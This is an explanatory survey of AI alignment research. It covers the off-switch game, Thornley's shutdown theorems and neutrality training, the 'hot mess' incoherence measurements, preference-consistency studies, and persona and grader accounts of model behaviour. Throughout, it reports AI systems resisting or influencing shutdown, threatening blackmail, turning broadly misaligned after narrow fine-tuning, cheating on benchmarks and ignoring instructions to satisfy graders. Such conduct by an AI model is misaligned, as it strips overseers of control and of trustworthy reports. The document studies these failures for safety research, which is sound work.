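*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the agent an incentive to keep a person in charge of the shutdown button, rather than removing the agent's interest in the button. In the game, a robot is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

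Suppose the robot estimates that its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains from letting the person control the switch because the person knows better than it does whether the action is good.

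Now let the person err with probability e, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Waiting is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e, or 6 − 14e, which falls to zero when e is about 0.43. Above that error rate this robot would do better to switch itself off, which is harmless. A more confident robot is more worrying:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops being best | What the robot does above that rate |
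|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |

A robot that is 99% sure will bypass anyone who makes mistakes more than about one time in fifty. Later analyses reached the same conclusion in more general settings. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a fully rational person never disables its switch, but a robot facing a less than rational person leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very unsure robot will keep asking and become too inefficient to be useful. The design therefore depends on the system's confidence matching its accuracy, even as it learns more.

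It also depends on the robot already trying to serve the person, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues gave an example of how this could go wrong, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what provides that satisfaction. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about how to satisfy the formula it was given but has no doubts about the formula itself, which is where the mistake is, so it would consider its programmers' objections irrelevant.

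### Agents that don't mind how long they run

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tries to identify exactly which assumptions lead an agent to interfere with its own shutdown. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. His assumptions are weaker than expected utility maximisation. They include that the agent's preferences aren't circular, that it thinks at least one step ahead, and that it doesn't object to tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens with one.

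An agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed, and Thornley proved that this will be rare. For example, an agent might discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it will care how long it runs.

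Thornley's remaining theorem is that a patient agent, one willing to give up something now for a larger gain later, will in some cases also give up something now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. This is uncomfortable because patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful on long tasks.

Thorstad accepts Thornley's mathematics but questions what it shows. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on walks but drops it when told to. Thornley's model includes no such instruction. A request to stop gives an agent new evidence that carrying on may be harmful and, if the agent cares about what people want, a new reason to comply. Thornley had anticipated part of this objection. He argues that an aversion to tampering with the shutdown button would be hard to train reliably, because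 the line between satisfying a user and manipulating one depends on complicated human judgements. Their real disagreement is about how strong such an aversion would be in a very capable agent, and neither has evidence about that.

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. For example, an ice cream customer may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length (*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, 2025). He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

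His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | If the run is short | If the run is long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each run length. If the run is short, allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives 0. If it is long, allowing gives 3 and resisting gives 2. Allowing is better in both cases, so the agent allows shutdown even though its goal is badly wrong. It acts as if it were certain that nothing it does can change when it is shut down.

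The argument only works if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down.

Thornley acknowledges other faults. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by honest work or steal $2, and will make a further $100 if nobody shuts it down early. Theft raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%, so its expected return is about $3, against $100 for honest work. Thornley's agent steals anyway, because theft brings in a dollar more for any given time of shutdown. He answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it. This is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but it depends on someone noticing the theft and on the reckless act not being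 a disaster in itself. The agent can also manage the news, as in the coin example, though Thornley expects the cost of such arrangements to discourage it.

To train this behaviour, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, invented a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent repeats a task many times without remembering its earlier choices. In each run its reward is the share it collected of the coins it could have reached in a run of that length, multiplied by a factor:

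factor = 0.9^(earlier runs of this length − all earlier runs ÷ number of possible lengths)

Cullen and colleagues used a value of 0.9. If two lengths are possible and the agent has already made two short runs, a third short run has a factor of 0.9 and a long one has a factor of about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember which length is due, it does best by choosing at random.

Cullen and colleagues tried this on agents that collect coins on a small grid. In one layout, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it is shut down, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. A fully neutral agent presses the button half the time and takes the best coin it can reach in either case. In new layouts, the trained agents came fairly close to this behaviour. They also collected more of the available coins in those layouts than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11% or 18%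 depending on the training method. The team suspects that choosing at random kept the neutral-trained agents from memorising the training layouts.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, the expanded version of the study, includes a harder test on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 500 new prompts, a model could pay to make a longer run more likely. Paying always raised its expected score but lowered its score at each length, as in the paperclip example. Before training, Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Training cut these to 0.30 and 0.23. Under the theory it should be zero, so the training only partly succeeded, although paying was almost never the trained models' most likely choice. In control tests, the trained Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when, under Thornley's theory, it should. It may have learned a cruder rule than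 the intended one, such as to avoid changing the timing of shutdown at all.

Thorstad thinks this design sacrifices too much usefulness. The study's measure of usefulness gives the maximum score for collecting the 2-point coin in a short run, yet the neutral agent averages 3 points, while an agent that always pressed the button would average 4. If the distant coin were worth 400 points, the neutral agent would still miss it half the time. Thornley replies that agents in real use always face some chance of each length, so they won't choose at random and will still make long-term investments. Even so, an agent with an hour left on a rented computer would not spend a minute asking for a second hour, however much good it could do in that time. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that an agent of this kind may plan for surviving a shutdown command as though survival were certain, when it is very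 unlikely.

### Whether trained systems have preferences of this kind

All these results are about systems whose preferences are stable enough for a proof to apply. If a model resists shutdown under one wording of a request and accepts it under another, no single ranking of outcomes describes its behavior. The theorems then don't imply that it will resist, but the safety proofs don't cover it either, because nobody can cancel out an incentive that comes and goes. Researchers have begun to look for resistance in agents' ordinary work, most recently with *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning any recorded run into a shutdown test.

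Before the special training in Cullen and colleagues' study, Qwen seemed to have a firm preference for long runs. Given plain choices between a short run and a long one, it put an average probability of 0.995 on the long one. When the choice involved probabilities, an agent that maximised its expected score would always have given something up for a longer run, and one with Thornley's neutrality never would have. Qwen's average probability of doing so was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42, so neither model behaved like the agents in the theorems, even though the questions were written to fit the theorems. Both are small language models, and multiple-choice questions about imaginary runs are a poor guide to what an agent does at work.

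People who expect stable goals reply that training and competition will make stronger systems fit the theory more closely. Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems able to improve themselves would be driven to clarify their goals and to act more like the rational agents of economics. A more modest version of the argument doesn't require self-improvement. An agent that undoes its own earlier work finishes fewer tasks, so it earns less reward, and customers are less likely to buy it. In Thornley's example, a coffee-fetching agent has no preference between two identical cups but bribes the barista to hand it the one on the right. This wastes its user's money, and training will tend to remove the habit.

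The reply is persuasive about behaviour within a task but weaker across tasks, because rewarding an agent for writing working code doesn't push it to want the same thing when it books a flight. To block a stop order halfway through a job, an agent only has to pursue the job's outcome consistently until the job ends, which is all the comparison of 0.95 with 0.7 requires. Hiding a wrong goal through months of testing requires a goal that persists from one task to the next. Evidence that models are inconsistent between tasks therefore counts much more against the prediction of long-term deception than against the prediction that an agent will resist being stopped mid-task.

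Pressure towards consistency could also undo Thornley's remedy. An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for nothing. It can avoid this by completing its preferences, but that would bring back the incentive to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but an agent can certainly do it. Experiments could test whether further training on hard tasks would teach an agent to keep its plans or to complete its preferences, but tests on small grids and multiple-choice prompts are too simple to show which.

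## The view that failures are mostly incoherent

The proofs about shutdown assume an agent that pursues its goals consistently, and the people who worry most about such agents expect consistency to grow with ability. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued in a 2023 essay that consistency may instead shrink as intelligence grows, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. Humans are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they drop commitments, change their minds about what they want and sabotage their own plans. If the theory holds for AI, a very capable system that goes wrong will usually be making mistakes rather than carrying out a harmful plan.

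### Why one goal is a lot to ask

Sohl-Dickstein thought that pursuing a single goal was a very strong constraint on behaviour, and one that gets harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. A thermostat pursues one goal perfectly because it can do only two things, but a language model can write sonnets, book flights and repair code, and it would have to use all of these abilities for that goal. He also noted that when the chatbots of the time misbehaved, their actions were ill-conceived and depended on small details of phrasing and on chance. They almost never seemed to be pursuing some other goal.

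Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, give a mathematical version of the argument. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state (here, the text so far) leads to the next. Systems that always work towards one fixed target are a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort.

That is true, but it proves little. Systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny share of possible systems, and engineers built those by training for them. Companies are now putting enormous effort into building agents that can finish long tasks. It is more useful to ask what a system learns first. It might learn the right target before it can pursue it reliably, or it might become reliable at pursuing targets while still having the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the second kind of system.

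Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying people he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, famous humans and human institutions. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals would explain their behaviour. Within each group (living creatures, institutions and AI models), entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

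This is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein presented it as a pilot. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. People may also find a clever creature's plans harder to guess, so a crow could look more aimless than a sea anemone simply because it does more.

### Splitting error into two parts

Hägele's team replaced opinions with a measurement. The researchers give a model the same question many times and split its error in two:

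error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose two models each score 80% on ten yes-or-no questions, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Model A always misses the same two questions. Its average on each of those is 0, a full point below a right answer, so its total bias² is 2. Its answers never change, so its variance is 0. Model B misses each question a fifth of the time. Its average on each question is 0.8, which is 0.2 below a right answer, so its bias² is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per question, or 0.4 in total. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per question, or 1.6 in total.

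| | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always misses the same two | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B: misses each a fifth of the time | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Coin-tosser: misses each half the time | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The first two models would seem equally good to an examiner who saw one test paper from each. Repairing them would be two very different problems, because Model A has two gaps to fill and Model B has no particular gap.

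The scale is easy to misread. The coin-tosser is as random as a model can be but scores only 0.5, because its average answer is also far from the truth. With this scoring, a model that is wrong 20% of the time can't score above 0.8, and one that is wrong half the time can't score above 0.5. The team used this scoring for its coding tasks and a formula based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions. It reports much the same pattern with each formula it tried.

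### What the measurements showed

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family in summer 2025, collecting at least 30 attempts at each question. Some questions came from multiple-choice tests of advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). In SWE-bench, agents had to fix real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests checked each repair. The models also answered a safety questionnaire on matters such as their own survival. Sonnet 4's answer to one question about being disconnected switched between the two options on almost every attempt, though the team chose that example as one of the most variable.

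The most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. On the science questions, the coding tasks and the questionnaire, error-incoherence was higher for the questions that models reasoned about for longer.

Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the team split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was much less consistent.

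This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and three more that a long argument can reach, so longer attempts would produce more varied answers, whoever was answering. Or the model's uncertainty on a given attempt may produce both the long reasoning and the unpredictable answer. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which also counts against length as the cause.

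Mistakes need not be random, as Model A shows. This answers some critics who thought the finding trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are random. On the coding tasks, a higher error rate also lowers the highest possible error-incoherence. Longer coding tasks had more error, yet the inconsistent share of that error still rose.

The results on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were no more consistent and may have been slightly less so, though that trend is noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

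The paper's summary stressed the cases in which larger models were less consistent, which critics called selective. The team's revised account fairly describes the relationship with model size as inconsistent. This supports the conclusion that making models bigger does not reliably make their remaining errors more consistent, but not the stronger claim in Sohl-Dickstein's essay that cleverer systems are less coherent.

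In one experiment, the team trained very small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They learned where the lowest point was before they learned to reach it reliably, as the hot mess theory predicts. However, every training example pointed towards the right target, so the networks had little chance to learn a wrong one. The CoinRun agent did learn a wrong target, from training levels that left room for one.

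### What error-incoherence leaves out

Error-incoherence compares separate attempts. It does not measure whether the steps within one attempt fit together. This differs from the everyday sense of "incoherent", which would describe someone who starts building a wall in the morning and knocks it down after lunch. An agent that picked a wrong aim at random at the start of each run and then pursued it skilfully for ten hours would look inconsistent across runs, even though each run was orderly. A stopped clock is perfectly coherent by this measure because its reading never changes. The team accepted that its original word, "incoherence", had caused confusion, and revised its account to make clear that it meant the errors.

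Varied behaviour can also serve a constant aim. A salesperson might try a different pitch on every customer, always with the aim of making a sale. The measure would detect that constant aim only if the researchers scored sales rather than pitches.

Bias is also different from a wrong goal. A model that misses the same chemistry question every time probably just doesn't know the chemistry, and one that was hiding a goal might answer correctly and add nothing to the error. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want, which would count as bias. He is right, but only if the test includes a situation in which the schemer acts.

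Error-incoherence measures a share of the error, not the amount, so a model that almost never fails can still score near 1 if its rare failures are scattered. Critics asked why this should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that when such a model does pursue a wrong goal, the goal will at least differ between copies and change over time. This would make a long conspiracy difficult, since many runs would have to pursue the same goal. It is much less reassuring about harm that one run can do alone. If one run in 10,000 pursues a harmful goal, a company that starts a million runs a day will have a hundred such runs every day.

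Greater ability can also make up for incoherence. In his essay, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it directs at its goal. By this measure, a system with an ability of 100 that directs only 30% of it at its goal achieves 30, while a system with an ability of 10 that directs 90% achieves 9. Humans are a precedent, because they decide what happens to gorillas despite their own incoherence.

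### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that the largest language models have mostly consistent preferences, which would be surprising if models were incoherent throughout. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers, for example, a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a horse and a horse to a parrot. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

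They also tried to summarise each model's choices with a single set of scores, called utilities. Each event gets an average score and some random spread, and the further apart two averages are, the more reliably the model should choose the event with the higher average. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviation of the difference is also 1, the model should choose the higher-scoring event about 84% of the time. The scores were better at predicting choices the researchers had held back for larger models than for smaller ones.

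The scores also had some connection to how models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show today's models resisting such changes.

Their most quoted result was that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed how much this result depended on the format of the question. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. In ordinary opinion surveys,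 listing the options in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words often moved leading models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

It would be a mistake to treat the exchange rate between lives as a settled value that GPT-4o would act on. But the neutral answers don't prove that the model has no leanings, since a company could easily train a chatbot to say that all lives are equal. They also don't undermine the finding about cycles, because a model that is indifferent between all countries has no cycles either. More generally, the method in *Utility Engineering* can hide instability. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option would appear indifferent.

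Both studies only asked models what they would choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. Given a short and a long version of the same job, the models chose the short one more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing crossword clues. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Wang and colleagues think nobody trained these preferences deliberately, and it is hard to see why a company would want a model that dislikes tedious work.

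More capable models again had fewer cycles, at least when choosing which everyday questions to answer. The correlation between capability and the cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It weakened to −0.60 when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. For professional tasks such as work in finance or real estate, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. How much consistency grows with capability may therefore depend on the kind of choice. Models also differ in how much framing affects them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, and a new framing of the scenario shifted some models by more than 20 percentage points but barely moved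 others.

### Several rankings in one model

An inconsistent chooser may have no ranking, or it may have several. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the second is often the better description. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings, with equal probability, each time it answers a question: parrot, kayak, horse; kayak, horse, parrot; or horse, parrot, kayak. Two of the three put the parrot above the kayak, two put the kayak above the horse, and two put the horse above the parrot. The tallied answers would form a cycle, a paradox voting theorists have known for centuries, with each preference holding two-thirds of the time even though every answer came from a consistent ranking.

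Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to judge which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the choices were too irregular to come from one ranking plus random noise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. Changes in wording or order did not explain the irregularities. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one, and the estimated number of rankings ranged from one to about five.

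These rankings need not be values. It took almost five rankings to explain the answers that one small model, OLMo 3 7B, gave about city populations, where the right order is a matter of fact, so some of the rankings may just be different patterns of error. Chawla and colleagues also don't claim that the rankings exist as separate parts inside the network. Still, their result shows why finding no single goal is different from finding no goal at all. A model with three rankings would give varying answers across attempts and have a high error-incoherence, even though each attempt might follow a ranking faithfully.

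A model's decisions can also be fairly consistent even when the model describes its priorities poorly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models, including GPT-5, descriptions of patients. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the patient had a certain condition and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From the two answers, they inferred how the model weighed one kind of error against another. For example, a doctor who thinks a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and who can't defer, should diagnose whenever the probability is above 20%. The models' decisions fitted a weighting of this kind to a substantial but imperfect degree. However, the models described their own weightings poorly when asked, and they struggled to adopt weightings that a user gave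 them. For a supervisor, a model's decisions would therefore be a more accurate guide to its priorities than its own account of them.

The preference studies and the hot mess measurements conflict less than they seem to. Most of the preference studies test choices that take one word, while the hot mess measurements show errors becoming less consistent as tasks get longer. A model might rank outcomes quite steadily and still become incoherent during a repair that takes a hundred steps. It would then have something like a goal but be unable to pursue it reliably. That would be good for safety only while the model remained unreliable, and companies are trying to make models more reliable on long tasks.

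### Accidents, and the results that would settle the matter

Hägele and colleagues expect industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. If most failures are like this, safety researchers should focus relatively less on restraining an AI that perfectly pursues the wrong goal, and more on accidents. Ordinary remedies such as averaging several attempts can help with accidents, provided nobody has already acted on the first attempt.

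The team makes an important exception for goals that designers train in by mistake. It divides bias into the model's failure to meet its training objective and the objective's failure to match what people wanted. As models improve, the first part and the variance should shrink towards zero, but the second part will stay, because a better model is only better at earning the badly chosen reward. The team believes its own test tasks had no serious fault of this kind, so its measurements are little guide to how large the exception is.

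Records of agents at work suggest that the systematic share of their failures is large. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat about 80% of the time. If each attempt counts as an error, the coding formula gives an error-incoherence of at most 0.2, and less if the model always cheated on some tasks and never on others. At least four-fifths of that failure was therefore systematic. This is compatible with the hot mess theory, since training may well have rewarded cheating, but a company that had prepared only for scattered accidents would have been unprepared for it.

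The measurements also stop at models from summer 2025, which are now several generations old. Researchers could repeat them fairly easily by giving each new model the same set of hard tasks. If the remaining errors became steadily more consistent, as critics of the hot mess theory expect, that would be strong evidence against it. Errors that stayed scattered while the models got much better at the tasks would support the theory.

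Long tasks need a different experiment, because a pass-or-fail score does not show what outcome a failed run was heading towards. Researchers would have to run the same long job many times, disturb some of the runs halfway through, and note the unwanted outcome that each failed run was heading towards. People who expect stable wrong goals should predict that the failed runs will head for the same few outcomes and return to them after a disturbance. Hägele and colleagues should predict that the runs will head for many different outcomes, and that they will vary more as the job gets longer. Each run might also hold firmly to one aim, but a different aim from other runs. Supervisors would then have to treat any single run as a possible opponent, but would have less reason to fear that the runs were working together.

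## The view that motives are borrowed from human text and training habits

On the character account, a model trained to predict human writing may also reproduce the motives of the people and fictional characters in it. A model that pursues different aims in different runs may therefore be playing different characters. On the grader account, reinforcement learning may leave a model with a habit of working as though someone were about to score it. Either way, a model can have recognisable motives without pursuing the same goal in every situation.

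### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) is the best-known early statement of the character account. Chatbots of the time typically started from hidden text that described a helpful assistant and gave samples of its conversation. The model then continued the text as such an assistant plausibly would. But the user's messages became part of the same text and could change the role. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail one user and claimed to be in love with another. Rejected lovers and AIs that attack people to protect themselves are both stock characters in the training text.

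A language model makes up its part as it goes along, unlike an actor who studies one in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, without having chosen an object. When the player gives up, it names something that fits all the answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object. Similarly, the conversation so far narrows the range of characters a model might be playing, without necessarily settling on one.

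This suggests a way to tell different kinds of falsehood apart. If a model is making something up, its answer will vary when someone regenerates it. If it has learned a wrong fact, it will repeat the same wrong answer. A model playing a liar may also be consistent, but it has to adapt the lie to what the listener knows. For example, a chatbot playing a crooked car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. To detect this, an investigator has to vary what the listener knows as well as repeat the question.

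Shanahan and colleagues argue that there is no true self behind these roles, but they don't find this very reassuring. Someone who sends money to a fraudulent chatbot loses it whether or not the chatbot was only playing a part. Their account describes models before fine-tuning, and they were unsure how well it would apply to fine-tuned models.

Marks and colleagues extend this view to today's assistants. A company trains its model to play a character, which they call the Assistant. To predict how a training example will change the Assistant, they ask what sort of person would give that answer to that request, and expect the Assistant to become more like that person. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a security class is just being helpful. This would explain why only the first kind of example made models hostile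 in general. Marks and colleagues liken this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

AI assistants sometimes behave as if they had taken on a person's whole identity. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Because the prompt strongly invited a villainous answer, this result is good evidence of where the model's answers come from but weak evidence of how it would act when doing real work.

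In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) apply a similar idea to situations rather than characters. They regard blackmail as an extreme kind of bargain, related to ultimatums and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A model that faces a threat and holds someone's secret may do what people in the training text often did in that position. On this theory, training on human preferences makes such behaviour less likely but does not remove the underlying pattern, so the behaviour can return under pressure.

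### Characters inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence that the characters a model has learned help to cause its behaviour. They studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, whether on insecure code or on other data such as bad advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank.

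The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. It produced 2.1 million features. The researchers compared GPT-4o's activity on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They then strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that made it misbehave most.

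The most powerful of the ten features, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to adopt a persona to get round its rules. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers without any retraining, and suppressing it made the misaligned models give fewer of them. The researchers limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, which makes it unlikely that the changes had simply broken the model.

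Reinforcement learning could have the same effect. When the team rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the model became misaligned, and its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a new role, such as a "bad boy persona". Because a score carries much less information than thousands of written answers, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a hostile character already in the network.

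Very little retraining reversed most of the change. The insecure-code model had learned from 6,000 examples, but after about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. After the same amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, 0.5% were misaligned. One would expect this if training mostly selects among existing characters. But some other kinds of misbehaviour did not return to their original levels, and after longer retraining the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. The work on conditional misalignment found that misaligned answers can also return when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

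The toxic persona feature might also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the misalignment tests still detected nothing. However, the researchers already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and could produce it easily. Finding an unknown problem after months of varied training would be much harder.

### Whether a character is steady enough to rely on

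An assistant's character can drift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model is behaving like an assistant. Some conversations, including emotional ones, could weaken this pattern, and the model then behaved less like an assistant.

Some of the Assistant's preferences persist even when the model is writing the user's words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message to continue, in which a user flips a coin to choose a task. Heads meant a simple probability question and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the model from which Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 typically gave both outcomes about the same probability.

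This is good news for anyone who wants training to make lasting changes, but it counts against the idea that the network is neutral and merely produces characters. Marks and colleagues leave open what else the network might contain. At one extreme, it has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it only simulates characters, and every goal belongs to one of them. A third possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a company trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. That character would be telling the truth as it knew it, but customers would still be misled, and a supervisor who had checked the honesty of every character would miss the deception.

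One model can also have conflicting tendencies within a single answer. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues think the model was combining two ideas of the Assistant, one who answers no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one who is knowledgeable. Wang and colleagues similarly found that strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Their misaligned models had mixtures of such features, and no model's behaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

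The character account can explain such cases a little too easily. If humanlike behaviour counts as good acting and bizarre behaviour as bad acting, no behaviour can be evidence against the account. It is most useful when someone uses it to predict an experiment's result beforehand, as with the rule about what each training example implies.

### Working for a grader

The grader account explains how a model could understand a plain instruction and still disregard it. Suppose a company trains a coding model on 1,000 tasks. In 990 of them, following the instruction and passing the automatic tests require the same behavior. In the other 10 they conflict, perhaps because the instruction forbids editing a file and the tests pass only if the model edits it. A model that always follows the instruction scores 990, and one that always satisfies the tests scores 1,000. The 990 ordinary tasks reward both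 habits equally, so only the other 10 affect which habit training strengthens. After that, the model may treat an instruction mainly as a clue to what the grader will reward, and may disregard it when it has a better clue.

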